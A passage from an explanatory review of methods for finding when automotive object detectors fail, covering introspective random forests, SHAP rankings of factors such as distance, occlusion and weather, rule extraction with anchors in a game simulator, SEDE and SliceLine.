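The paper then distinguishes three levels at which something can be insufficient: the input factors, the data, and the machine learning model. The input factors may omit a condition that affects the detector or record it too coarsely. The data may have too few rows for some conditions, even if the columns are right. The model itself may be too simple. For example, a tree limited to three tests cannot represent a weakness that depends on four conditions.

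Finding the right level matters because each needs a very different remedy. More driving in fog is expensive and achieves little if the table has no column for the relevant property of the fog. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) has since covered the data level in more detail. It follows ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and analyses the hazards that insufficient data can cause, covering data collection, annotation, curation and maintenance.

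It is unclear from the abstract whether "model" in the third level means the forest, the black-box model or both. The difference matters because the detector may work well in fog even if the forest predicts badly there. The forest could also predict perfectly that the detector will miss every pedestrian in a certain condition, in which case the problem is in the detector.

### From homogeneous clusters to equivalence classes

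Kurzidem and colleagues report that homogeneous clusters of data can reveal technical limitations, which they then assign to equivalence classes. A cluster is homogeneous if the black-box model's results are nearly the same for all its cases. For example, a leaf of a tree in the random forest might contain pedestrians more than 45 m away in the dark, almost all of whom the detector misses. A plausible limitation is that the camera records too few bright pixels of a person at that distance.

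The paper takes the software-testing term "equivalence class" from ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving. It means a set of inputs that a program should treat the same way, so that a few tests can cover all of them. If a conventional braking program brakes whenever the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, then 0.4 and 1.1 seconds belong to the same class. A tester tries one or two values in the class and a few close to the limit. This is justified because all the values in the class pass through the same branch of the code.

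A detector has no such branches, but homogeneous leaves offer a replacement, with classes described in words such as "over 45 m away" and "dark". The justification is weaker, because it rests on the cases observed so far. If a detector finds all of 10 randomly chosen pedestrians from a class, the upper 95% confidence limit for its miss rate in that class is still 26%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

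With 100 pedestrians the limit falls to 3%. One or two tests per class are therefore not enough for a detector, even if the class is good. Engineers also have to use new cases for these tests, because a large forest has thousands of leaves and a few of the small ones will look homogeneous by chance.

### How elimination pointed to fog density

A cluster in which the black-box model's results vary widely is harder to explain, because the recorded factors are alike. The 2023 paper's method is to analyse each of the three levels separately and narrow down the cause by elimination. In the case study, this identified "fog density" as an input factor missing from the introspective model.

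The law of total variance shows why elimination can work. For any target *Y*, such as the box shift, and the recorded factors *X*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The first term is the variation that a perfect model could predict from these factors. The second is the variation among cases with identical factors, which no model can predict from them.

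Suppose a table contains 400 pedestrians in fog with the same distance, occlusion and light. The average shift is 4 pixels for the 200 in thin fog and 16 pixels for the 200 in thick fog, with a variance of 4 within each group. The table has no column for fog density, so the best possible prediction is 10 pixels for everyone, and the variance around it is 40. Adding more images of the same kind leaves the variance near 40, and replacing the forest with a boosted model does not reduce it either. The remaining possible cause is a missing factor. If an engineer then records the fog density, a single split reduces the variance to 4.

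Physics makes fog density a plausible candidate. Rothmeier and Huber explain that droplets in fog scatter light and reduce contrast, colour saturation and the sharpness of contours, and that these effects grow with distance. In the standard formula for uniform fog, the share of contrast that remains at distance *d* is

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{3}{V}$$

where *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 200 m, a pedestrian 40 m away keeps about 55% of the original contrast. With a visibility of 50 m, only 9% remains. A column that says just "fog: yes" would treat these two pedestrians as the same.

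Ruling out the data and the model does not prove that a factor is missing, because the unpredictable part of the variance also includes the detector's reactions to accidental pixel patterns that nobody could name or measure. If a factor is missing, elimination does not identify it. Someone has to look at the puzzling images, propose a factor such as fog density, and test whether including it improves the predictions. The abstract does not give the result of any such test.

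Kurzidem and colleagues call fog density an "unknown unknown", a term they link to ISO 21448, where it means a hazardous condition that the developers have not identified. Engineers have long known that fog impairs cameras, so fog density was unknown only in that the introspective model had no column for it. The case study therefore shows that the method can reveal a factor missing from a table, which is easier than discovering a new hazard. A blind test would be stronger evidence. One team could remove a factor from a simulated data set, and a second team could try to identify it by elimination.

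## Which known factors go with detection errors in recorded traffic?

Kurzidem and colleagues found one factor missing from their table, but their abstracts include no ranking of the factors in it. Other groups have ranked factors using public recordings of real traffic. They largely agree that detectors miss distant, small or partly hidden objects, and that rain has little effect. The recordings probably explain the finding about rain more than the detectors do.

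Most of these rankings use SHAP values. It helps to know how researchers calculate them, because the same model can yield different rankings.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. In SHAP, the factors take the place of the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for one object and its average prediction. For a set *N* of *M* factors, the share of factor *i* is

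$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the expected prediction given only the factors in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in that prediction when factor *i* is added. This change depends on which factors are already in *S*, so the formula averages it over every order in which the factors can be added.

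The invented decision tree with three leaves predicts a miss rate of 7% for pedestrians up to 30 m away, 30% for those farther away and at most half hidden, and 80% for those farther away and more than half hidden. The average over all 1,000 pedestrians is 20%. An engineer might want to explain the 80% for one distant, mostly hidden pedestrian. If only the distance is known, the prediction is 50%, the miss rate beyond 30 m. If only the occlusion is known, the prediction is a weighted average of the tree's near and far branches. Since 70% of the pedestrians are near and 30% are far, this is 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 80%, or about 29%.

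If the engineer learns the distance first, it adds 30 percentage points (from 20 to 50), and the occlusion then adds another 30. In the opposite order, occlusion adds 9 points and distance adds 51. The SHAP values are the averages:

$$\phi_{\text{distance}} = \frac{30 + 51}{2} = 40.5 \qquad \phi_{\text{occlusion}} = \frac{9 + 30}{2} = 19.5$$

Together they make 60 points, exactly the difference between 80% and 20%. This sum property holds for every prediction and any number of factors.

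With 15 factors there are 32,768 subsets to consider, and each additional factor doubles the number. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, presented a faster algorithm for trees. It goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf. For *T* trees with up to *L* leaves and depth *D*, and with *M* factors, the computing time grows with *TLD*² instead of *TL*2<sup>*M*</sup>. They could explain a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 factors in 0.08 seconds.

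The same paper gives a reason not to use the older measure of importance, which adds up how much each factor's splits reduce impurity. Lundberg and colleagues constructed two small trees in which a factor influences the prediction more in the second tree, but this measure gives it a lower importance there, which cannot happen with SHAP values.

They have a different weakness, which appears when factors are correlated. Suppose that 80 of the 700 near pedestrians in the example are also more than half hidden. That is 11%, compared with 40% of the distant ones. There are now several defensible ways to fill in a factor that one does not know, and they lead to different SHAP values for the same pedestrian and the same tree:

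| How to fill in the unknown factor | Distance | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| From the proportions in the tree's branches | 40.5 | 19.5 |
| From all 1,000 pedestrians | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| From the pedestrians who share the known factor | 29.6 | 30.4 |

Each row adds up to 60, but distance is twice as important as occlusion in the first row and slightly less important than occlusion in the last. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that the fast algorithm for trees has two versions, which correspond to the first two rows, and that they give different results whenever factors are correlated. Distance, box size and occlusion are nearly always correlated in traffic, so a small difference between factors in a SHAP ranking means little.

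SHAP values explain a single prediction. To rank factors over a whole data set, researchers calculate SHAP values for many objects and average the absolute values for each factor. This average depends on how strongly and how often a factor affects predictions, so a factor that decides the outcome for a few pedestrians but is irrelevant to all others will rank low.

### What three camera detectors missed in Boston and Singapore

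Ponn and colleagues took 102,000 images from 850 scenes in nuScenes, set aside 300 of the scenes for the introspective data set, and compared three detectors. SSD is fast but comparatively inaccurate, RetinaNet is a newer design that also works in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN first looks for promising regions and then examines them. Each detector got its own random forest:

| Detector | Objects found | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner result | Accuracy of the forest |
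|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 47% | 53% | 84.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 67% | 67% | 81.4% |
| RetinaNet | 69% | 69% | 82.6% |

The forest for SSD beats the trivial guess by about 32 percentage points, and the other two by about 14. SSD is especially poor at small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles, and this is probably the kind of weakness that a forest can easily predict from the size of the box. (Splitting the data by image probably makes all three accuracies slightly too high.)

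For RetinaNet, the forest predicted 73% of the misses. When it predicted that RetinaNet would find an object, RetinaNet missed it about 12% of the time. These predictions are accurate enough for finding patterns in the misses, but an engineer could not rely on them to tell whether RetinaNet would detect a particular pedestrian.

Ponn and colleagues also examined each factor separately, without the forest. They sorted the objects into groups, for example by distance, and calculated the difference in recall between the best and the worst group. They ignored groups of 100 objects or fewer. Some of the results for RetinaNet were:

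| Factor | Difference in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Box size in pixels | 88 |
| Detailed object class | 78 |
| Occlusion | 41 |
| Share of the object outside the image | 40 |
| Distance | 37 |
| Orientation towards the camera | 18 |
| Night | 11 |
| Rain | 1 |

The detectors found none of the objects with the smallest boxes. They needed a box of at least 200 to 400 pixels, roughly a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 20 to 40 high. Recall rose to nearly 90% for larger boxes and fell again for the very largest, perhaps because an object that fills the image no longer shows the features the network has learned. Objects seen from the side were harder to find than those seen from the front or back. The detectors were about 10% more likely to detect adults than children. These trends had the same direction for all three detectors, which suggests that they reflect the task and the data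 more than one network's design.

This measure favours factors with many groups, since one very bad group is enough to produce a large difference, and rain has only two groups. The SHAP ranking, which Ponn and colleagues calculated from 1,000 randomly chosen objects, is less sensitive to such extremes. Occlusion and object class ranked highest, and rain again ranked last. Box size no longer ranked first, presumably because distance and class contain much of the same information about an object, so the SHAP calculation splits the importance among the three.

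Ponn and colleagues also explained the prediction for one pedestrian. Their forest predicts the probability of a *detection*, so a positive SHAP value here means that a factor raises that probability. The short distance and the fact that the whole body was inside the image raised it, while the small bounding box and the class "pedestrian" lowered it. These contributions nearly cancelled, so the prediction was 0.600, only 0.029 below the average of 0.629. Because 0.600 is above 0.5, the forest predicted a detection, and RetinaNet did detect the pedestrian. Ponn and colleagues call the conditions "very challenging", which seems exaggerated for a prediction so close to the average. A missed pedestrian with a low predicted probability of detection would have been a better example for a safety analysis.

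### Measuring factors without a forest

A SHAP ranking describes the forest, which may not match the detector. Kuznietsov and colleagues raised this objection to Ponn's method in the first version of their study and left the forest out. They restored it in a later version, alongside Kendall's tau and mutual information, two measures that need no model.

Kendall's tau measures whether one quantity tends to rise with another. It compares the objects in pairs. If the more distant of two pedestrians is the one that the detector missed, the pair is concordant, and if the nearer one is, the pair is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs, the usual version for data with ties is

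$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_x)(n_0 - n_y)}}$$

where *n*₀ is the number of all pairs, and *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ are the numbers of pairs with equal distances and with equal outcomes. Take four pedestrians at 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, of whom the detector misses those at 20 and 40 m. Three pairs are concordant, one is discordant, and two have equal outcomes, so tau is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41. With a yes/no outcome it can't get close to 1. Even if a detector missed every pedestrian beyond a certain distance and no others, tau would be at most about 0.71 in a large data set.

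Tau underestimates relationships that change direction, such as Ponn's result that recall is low for both very small and very large boxes. Mutual information can capture these. It measures how much the uncertainty about the outcome *Y* falls when one learns the factor *X*:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

In the invented data set, the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians, which gives an uncertainty *H*(*Y*) of 0.72 bits. Knowing whether a pedestrian is more than 30 m away reduces this to 0.56 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.16 bits. Mutual information is 0 if the factor and the outcome are independent. Unlike tau, it has no sign, so it cannot show whether misses become more or less common with distance.

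Both measures are calculated for one factor at a time and cannot separate factors that occur together. In the first version, which covered four detectors and all object classes, the volume of the object's box had the highest mutual information with errors. But volume depends strongly on class, since a bus is larger than a pedestrian. When Kuznietsov and colleagues analyzed cars alone, the mutual information for box dimensions fell, although volume still ranked highest.

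Mutual information is also necessarily low if a detector makes few errors. PointPillars, a lidar detector, missed only 2% of the cars, which left just 0.14 bits of uncertainty to explain, so no factor could have reached a high value. It had the lowest values of the four detectors. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that it may be robust to the factors they examined, but the few misses might still all have happened in the same condition.

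### Cameras and lidar miss different pedestrians

The later version focuses on pedestrians and compares six detectors, three using camera images and three using lidar, on the nuScenes validation set. All six locate objects in three dimensions, so a miss can also mean that the detector placed the pedestrian too far from the true position.

For the camera detectors, misses were associated mainly with distance, occlusion and apparent size (the angle a pedestrian takes up as seen from the car). Distance mattered less for lidar. For two of the three lidar detectors, Megvii and TransFusion-L, the leading factors were occlusion and the pedestrian's velocity and posture. These two missed people standing, sitting or lying down more often than people moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues think the body's pose may change how many laser pulses come back and how strong they are. The finding matters for safety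 because someone standing at the kerb may be about to step into the road.

The camera detectors produced more false positives at greater distances. For the lidar detectors, the forest relied most on the length of the predicted box, while wind direction and time of day had the highest mutual information. Wind direction probably helps identify the scene, as other weather values do, rather than causing false positives itself. Some scenes would have more false positives because some streets contain more objects that look like pedestrians.

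PointPillars was an exception. Its misses had high mutual information with posture, velocity and occlusion, as with the other lidar detectors. But these factors ranked low by SHAP, while the pedestrian's length, the distance and the location ranked high. Even the dew point had a moderate influence. Kuznietsov and colleagues infer that some factors act differently in combination, and add that equally accurate forests can have different structures. A forest that had learned to recognise individual scenes would also produce a ranking like this, in which location and dew point have influence.

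The forest's accuracy on new scenes would help decide between these explanations, but Kuznietsov and colleagues report no accuracy for any of their forests. SHAP values correctly break down a forest's predictions even when those predictions are no better than guesses. The results for the other five detectors are more convincing where tau and mutual information agree. The SHAP ranking is weak evidence for PointPillars, where the methods conflict.

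### Why rain came last

The studies on nuScenes cannot support the conclusion that rain and fog hardly matter to detectors, because the data contain so little bad weather. Even the haziest scene that Kuznietsov and colleagues found, with a visibility of 6.3 km, was practically clear at the distances that matter in a town. By the formula for uniform fog, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps about 98% of the original contrast at that visibility, compared with 47% in real fog with a visibility of 200 m.

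A SHAP ranking also hides conditions that are dangerous but rare. Suppose a condition applies to a share *q* of the pedestrians and raises the chance of a miss by δ, regardless of the other factors. Its SHAP value is (1 − *q*)δ for the pedestrians it affects and −*q*δ for everyone else. The average without signs is

$$\overline{|\phi|} = 2q(1-q)\,|\delta|$$

If fog affects 1% of the pedestrians and adds 40 percentage points to their chance of a miss, its average is about 0.8 points. A mild occlusion that affects half of the pedestrians and adds only 10 points has an average of 5, so it ranks far above fog. If the data include no fog, its average is 0, however harmful fog may be. Engineers looking for rare hazards should therefore examine the SHAP values of the affected pedestrians separately. In this example, the value for a pedestrian in fog is almost 40 points.

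The simple rain label in nuScenes has similar limits. In Ponn's data, recall differed between wet and dry images by only 1 point for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and by 7 points for SSD. Kuznietsov and colleagues take the small effect as a further sign that the recordings contain only light rain.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) also uses nuScenes, to examine distance and rain as potential triggering conditions for lidar detection. It counts a scene as rainy if the word "rain" appears in its description, so a scene described as "after rain" would also count. It leaves out night scenes so that the rainy and clear images do not also differ in lighting. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results still cover only rain as heavy as that in the recordings.

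Researchers can also create the disturbance themselves. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) artificially blocked parts of the sensor data for BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar. This made detection worse, especially when the lidar was blocked. Experimenters can choose how severe such a disturbance is, so its effect is much easier to see than that of light rain in Singapore. However, blocked sensor data may not resemble what a real storm does to a sensor.

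### Detection that improves with snowfall

Recordings with more varied weather do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) applied Kuznietsov's method to five lidar detectors and two data sets from snowy regions. One data set, WADS-3D, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and contains about 30,000 labelled cars. Falling snow made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points in its lidar scans, a range wide enough to give a good chance of detecting any effect of snowfall.

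The detectors found cars better in heavier snow. To see whether the snowflakes caused this, Yang and Bos filtered them out of the scans. On WADS-3D, filtering raised average precision by 6.7% on average, so the flakes did disturb the detectors. On the Canadian data set CADC, it made almost no difference. On both data sets, results still improved with heavier snowfall after filtering.

The number of laser points returned from each car was an important factor in the forests. On WADS-3D, this number and the distance accounted for about 40–50% of the total SHAP importance, while snowfall accounted for less than 3%. The average number of points per car rose with snowfall (a correlation of 0.82), but the average distance did not change significantly. That correlation is between averages over groups of images, so the link for individual cars may be much weaker. Yang and Bos think that snow lying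 on a car makes it bigger and scatters laser light more evenly than smooth paint, so more light returns to the sensor. Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered cars support this.

Snow can therefore influence detection even though snowfall has low SHAP importance. If snow on a car increases the number of points, a forest that has a column for the points gains little predictive value from a column for snowfall. Someone who looked only at detection rates by snowfall could wrongly conclude that heavy snow is safe. The result covers only cars. Snow may not help a detector find a pedestrian, who has much less surface for it to settle on, and Yang and Bos leave this for future work. Like Kuznietsov's group, they do not report how accurately their forests predict.

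### Rankings that change with distance

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. Of these objects, 38% were found by both detectors, 22% only by the lidar detector, 9% only by the camera detector, and 31% by neither. Among pedestrians, 37% were found by neither.

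They then fitted a boosted tree model to predict which of the four outcomes would occur, and split the data by scene. The F1 score, averaged over the four outcomes, was 0.69, compared with about 0.14 for a model that always predicts "both". The model was least reliable for objects that only the camera detector found, with an F1 score of 0.45, so the factors behind this outcome are the least certain.

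To calculate SHAP values, Cao and colleagues divided the objects into four distance zones and filled in unknown factors only from objects in the same zone. Otherwise the calculation might combine a pedestrian 45 m away with the hundreds of laser points that come back from a nearby truck. A different factor led in each zone:

| Distance from the car | Objects that neither detector found | Leading factor | Its share of SHAP importance |
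|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5% | Number of laser points | 36% |
| 10–30 m | 20% | Object class | 23% |
| 30–50 m | 35% | Box volume | 34% |
| Over 50 m | 58% | Distance | 40% |

The usual ranking over all objects put the number of laser points first, distance second and object class third. This order did not hold in any of the zones. Within 10 m, distance ranked only fourth, partly because it can't vary much over that range, the same effect as with rain. For a car braking in town, the pedestrians in the first two zones matter most, so engineers who rely on a ranking dominated by distant objects could focus on the wrong factor.

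Some of these findings held in two other collections of recorded traffic, KITTI and Waymo, which use different sensors. Without refitting, Cao and colleagues' model reached about 90% of the F1 score of models fitted to those data. The number of laser points was again the leading factor within 10 m, and distance was the leading factor beyond 50 m.

"Explaining the Safety of Automotive Neural Networks with Simple Introspective Models" leaves out weather and lighting on the grounds that a label for the whole scene cannot explain why the camera detector found one pedestrian in a rainy image and missed the next. This holds for two pedestrians in the same image, but the label could still explain why a detector misses more pedestrians in rainy scenes than in dry ones, provided that the recordings include enough scenes in heavy rain.

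## Can the conditions for failure be stated as short rules?

An engineer who knows from a ranking that distance and occlusion matter most still doesn't know at what distance the detector becomes unreliable, or whether occlusion matters for a nearby pedestrian. The engineer can learn both from a rule such as "over 30 m away and more than half hidden". Engineers can also act on the rule by staging the situation on a test track, collecting more training images of it, or excluding it from the operational design domain.

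### Precision, coverage and anchors

Each path through a decision tree joins its conditions into a rule of this kind. The rule's precision is the share of the cases satisfying it that have the predicted result. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. (This precision belongs to the rule and is separate from the detector's precision, which reflects false alarms.) The invented data set of 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 200, gives these values:

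| Rule for a miss | Precision | Coverage | Share of the 200 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m away | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Over 30 m away and more than half hidden | 80% | 12% | 48% |

The extra condition raises precision but leaves more of the misses unexplained. Precision means little without coverage, because a rule could reach 100% precision by describing a single missed pedestrian in enough detail.

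An anchor is a rule built from one case. It lists a few conditions under which the model's prediction for that case hardly ever changes, even if other factors do. Marco Túlio Ribeiro and colleagues published the method in 2018. The invented tree predicts a detection for every pedestrian up to 30 m away, so for a pedestrian 12 m away in the rain, "up to 30 m away" is an anchor and doesn't need to include rain or occlusion. For a pedestrian 41 m away and 60% hidden, the anchor needs both distance and occlusion. Anchors are local sufficient conditions, meaning that they are enough for the prediction in cases similar to the original. Other cases can get the same prediction for other reasons.

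The anchor "up to 30 m away" describes the tree with perfect precision, but the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in that range. Engineers therefore also have to measure an anchor's precision on the detector's own results.

### Four scenes in *Grand Theft Auto V*

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues extracted rules of both kinds for SqueezeDet, a detector they had trained on 10,000 images from the game. They wrote four traffic scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which the user can give ranges instead of fixed values. The first program puts the camera car at a fixed spot by the entrance to an elevated highway. It places another car on a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 m away and turned by up to 90° to either side. The time of day varies between 6:00 and 18:00. Scenic draws random versions of the scene, and the game renders them.

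For each scene, the researchers used 950 images to find rules and another 950 to test them, labelling each image correct or incorrect by SqueezeDet's F1 score on it. The anchor method needs predictions for many variations of each image, and rendering them all would have been very inefficient. They therefore fitted a random forest to predict from the scene's settings whether SqueezeDet would be correct, and applied the anchor method to the forest.

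Among the candidate rules, they kept the one with the highest precision on the test images. If several were equal, they took the one with the highest coverage, and then the one with the fewest factors. To check the rules for failures, they added each rule to the Scenic program as a constraint and generated 500 new images. The best rules had these effects:

| Scene | Correct images: all → under the rule | Incorrect images: all → under the rule |
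|---|---|---|
| 1. Car on a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| 2. One car hides another at a junction | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| 3. Three cars merge in front of a rising sun | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| 4. One car cuts in, another crosses the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

The figures for correct images are probably a little too high, because they come from the test images that Kim and colleagues used to choose the rules. The figures for failures are more reliable because they come from new images.

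All four of the best rules for correct images also relied on SqueezeDet's internal signals. Kim and colleagues split the correct images by whether a particular pattern of neuron activity occurred, and searched for rules describing each part. Without this step, the best precisions were 84.3%, 81.1%, 78.7% and 95.0%, so the named factors alone accounted for most of the gain. For failures, the best rules in three of the four scenes did not use the internal signals.

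The table does not show that the rules for failures had very low recall on the original test images, in some cases zero, so they accounted for few or none of the failures. The rule for scene 4 shows why. It requires three cars to be of three particular models and restricts three of their colour values to narrow ranges. If Scenic chose the models and colours at random, as it does by default, only about one scene in 180,000 would satisfy the rule, so the 950 images used to find it would probably include no more than one example. (Kim and colleagues report that the rule covers 87% of the feature space, which must measure something other than the share of scenes that satisfy it.) More than half of the new images that fit this description did fail, so the rule is not an accident, but it applies to very few scenes.

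In scene 2, the rules for success and failure both require a time after 7:30 and any weather except the game's "neutral" setting. They differ mainly in whether the car blocking the view is more or less than 11.3 m away. An engineer who read only the failure rule might blame the time of day or the weather, without knowing that the success rule includes the same conditions.

### A short rule that explains nothing

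The best rule for correct detection in scene 1 has a single condition: the other car's x coordinate on the game's map is at least −198.1. This condition gives no physical reason for the result, but Kim and colleagues used the camera's fixed position to work out that it means the other car is more than 11 m away. The rule for failures in the same scene also links failure to short distances, requiring a distance of at most 8.84 m, a slightly lower x coordinate and a car model called Pranger.

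They call it counter-intuitive that the detector does worse on close cars. This may be the same effect that Ponn and colleagues found in real images, where recall also fell for the very largest boxes. But moving the car along the x axis changes its distance, its place in the image and the background behind it, and the rule cannot separate their effects.

Translating a coordinate into a distance may lose part of what the rule captured, as an experiment in the Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* suggests. Researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and changed nothing else. The network recognised near pedestrians better than distant ones, but its performance was not symmetric across the scene, so something besides distance affected it.

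If engineers moved the camera to another junction, the rule based on the coordinate would no longer apply, but "more than 11 m away" might still hold. Kim and colleagues included distance in the table as a separate factor, but they selected rules for precision, coverage and brevity, not for how easily an engineer could understand them. The simplest remedy is to leave map coordinates out of the table, even if the best remaining rule is a little less precise.

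### Do rules from a simulator hold on the road?

The main objection to these results is that they all come from a game. SqueezeDet was trained on game images and the failures were on game images too, so the rules describe a detector that nobody would use in a real car. The game also added things that the program didn't specify. In scene 2, pedestrians appeared close to the camera at random, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. Users couldn't remove the pedestrians, and the game recorded no data about them, so no rule could mention them.

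Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, criticise Kim's method because it cannot be applied to real images. Their own data show how large the gap can be. They worked with networks for monitoring drivers, which either classify the direction of the head or locate 27 points on the face. They trained these networks on simulated images, fine-tuned them on a mixture that included real ones, and tested them on both:

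| Network | Correct on simulated images | Correct on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 87.1% | 51.7% |
| Head direction, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 51.0% |
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 80.1% |

The simulated result is more than 30 percentage points too high for head direction and more than 30 too low for points on the face. Some of the error may come from differences in the people and poses shown, and the 500 real test images for head direction show only one person. Still, a failure rate measured in a simulator is a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

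A rule can still be useful if its condition also makes failure more likely in reality, even if the exact rate differs. Engineers can check this with a small set of real photographs if the rule names something they can recreate, which an x coordinate on a game's map is not. Suppose a rule raises the failure rate from 35% to 87% in the simulator, and engineers take 20 independent real photographs that satisfy it. If the real failure rate is also 87%, the detector should fail on about 17 of them. If the condition makes no difference and the real failure rate is 35%, it should fail on about 7, and the probability of 13 or more failures is below 1%.

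### Starting from real failures

Fahmy and colleagues reply to the objection with SEDE, a method that starts from failures on real images and uses the simulator mainly to describe them. It groups the failures without anyone naming what they have in common. For each failed image, it computes heat maps of how much each neuron in the network's internal layers contributed to the output. It then clusters images with similar heat maps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason.

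Real photographs have no table of settings, so SEDE searches for simulated images that resemble each cluster. It uses genetic algorithms, which repeatedly change and combine the settings of the best images found so far. One search looks for varied images whose heat maps place them in the cluster. A second looks for similar images on which the network fails. The last looks for images that the network handles correctly but that are as similar as possible to those failures. These closely matched pairs help locate the boundary between success and failure.

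SEDE then applies the rule-learning algorithm PART to the simulator settings. PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the leaf with the most cases into a rule, removes those cases and starts again. The rules form an ordered list in which each applies only if no earlier rule did, so a reader has to keep the earlier rules in mind. In one example from the paper, SEDE turns a list of five rules into a formula with 11 conditions, many of them redundant. When simplified, the formula predicts failure if the driver's head is tilted back by more than 10° and is either turned by more than 50°, or turned by at least 13° and tilted sideways by more than 60°.

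SEDE adds the first of these conditions separately, because PART leaves out any setting that has similar values in the failed and correct images. SEDE includes the range of such a setting among the failed images, since that range may be part of what the cluster has in common. But each search keeps only 25 images, so a range may partly reflect which images the search happened to find.

SEDE found rules for 26 of 31 clusters. For four of the other five, it could not generate any matching images. For the fifth, it found no failures, possibly because the real cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. Rules learned from a table of recorded traffic have the same limit when the table lacks a column for the cause. The more realistic simulator, which has 23 settings instead of 13, produced matching images for all 11 of its clusters, but the three searches for one cluster took about 400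 hours on average, compared with 80 for the simpler simulator.

To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 simulated images for each. For 25 of the 26 rules, the network did significantly worse on these than on random simulated images. The size of the effect varied widely. On the images for one head-direction rule, accuracy fell from 87% to 6%, but for another it fell only to 80%.

This test also takes place in the simulator. Better evidence that the rules carry over comes from retraining, because the final test used real images. Fahmy and colleagues added 50 simulated images per rule to the training data and compared the result with adding the same number of random simulated images:

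| Network | Before | With random images | With images from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| Head direction, more realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Points on the face | 80.1% | 77.4% | 86.1% |

Retraining on random images made two of the three networks worse, while retraining on images from the rules improved all three, so the rules must have captured something about the real failures. In every run, the researchers trained three networks and kept the one that did best on the test images. All the retrained accuracies are therefore somewhat too high, but the comparison between the two methods is fair. The evidence concerns faces inside a car. Road scenes vary much more, so a simulator would have to reproduce many more conditions to match a pedestrian detector's failures.

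### Searching real images for weak subgroups

A different reply is to do without the simulator. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, search real images for subgroups with unusually many misses. Experts first list the dimensions that matter for safety, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions in words, then labels each pedestrian on most of these dimensions. An algorithm called SliceLine tries every single label and every pair of labels, and gives each subgroup *S* a score:

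$$\text{score} = 0.95\,\frac{e_S - e}{e} - 0.05\,\frac{n - n_S}{n_S}$$

Here *e* is the miss rate among all *n* pedestrians, and *e*<sub>S</sub> is the miss rate among the *n*<sub>S</sub> pedestrians in the subgroup. The second term penalises small subgroups. In the invented data, the pedestrians over 30 m away score 1.31, and those who are also more than half hidden score 2.48. A subgroup of ten pedestrians, all of whom the detector missed, would score −1.15, even though its rule has perfect precision. Unlike a tree, SliceLine does not have to choose a first split, so it can report overlapping subgroups. Its rules are short because Gannamaneni and colleagues allow at most two conditions.

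Other methods cluster the images without fixed dimensions. They can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list, but people may not be able to tell what the images in a cluster have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three of these methods on an image classifier that often failed to recognise celebrities wearing hats as persons. One of them, DOMINO, put 64% of the failures into a single cluster and described it with phrases such as "a band photo of a person", which would give an engineer little help in collecting new training data.

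The price of using named dimensions on real images is that CLIP's labels are often wrong. To correct for this, people check 60 images for each label and estimate two proportions. One, *p*, is the share of images labelled with a condition that really have it, and the other, *q*, is the share labelled without it that really lack it. If *a* and *b* are the miss rates in the two labelled groups, the corrected miss rate for the condition is

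$$e_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{a\,q - b\,(1-p)}{p + q - 1}$$

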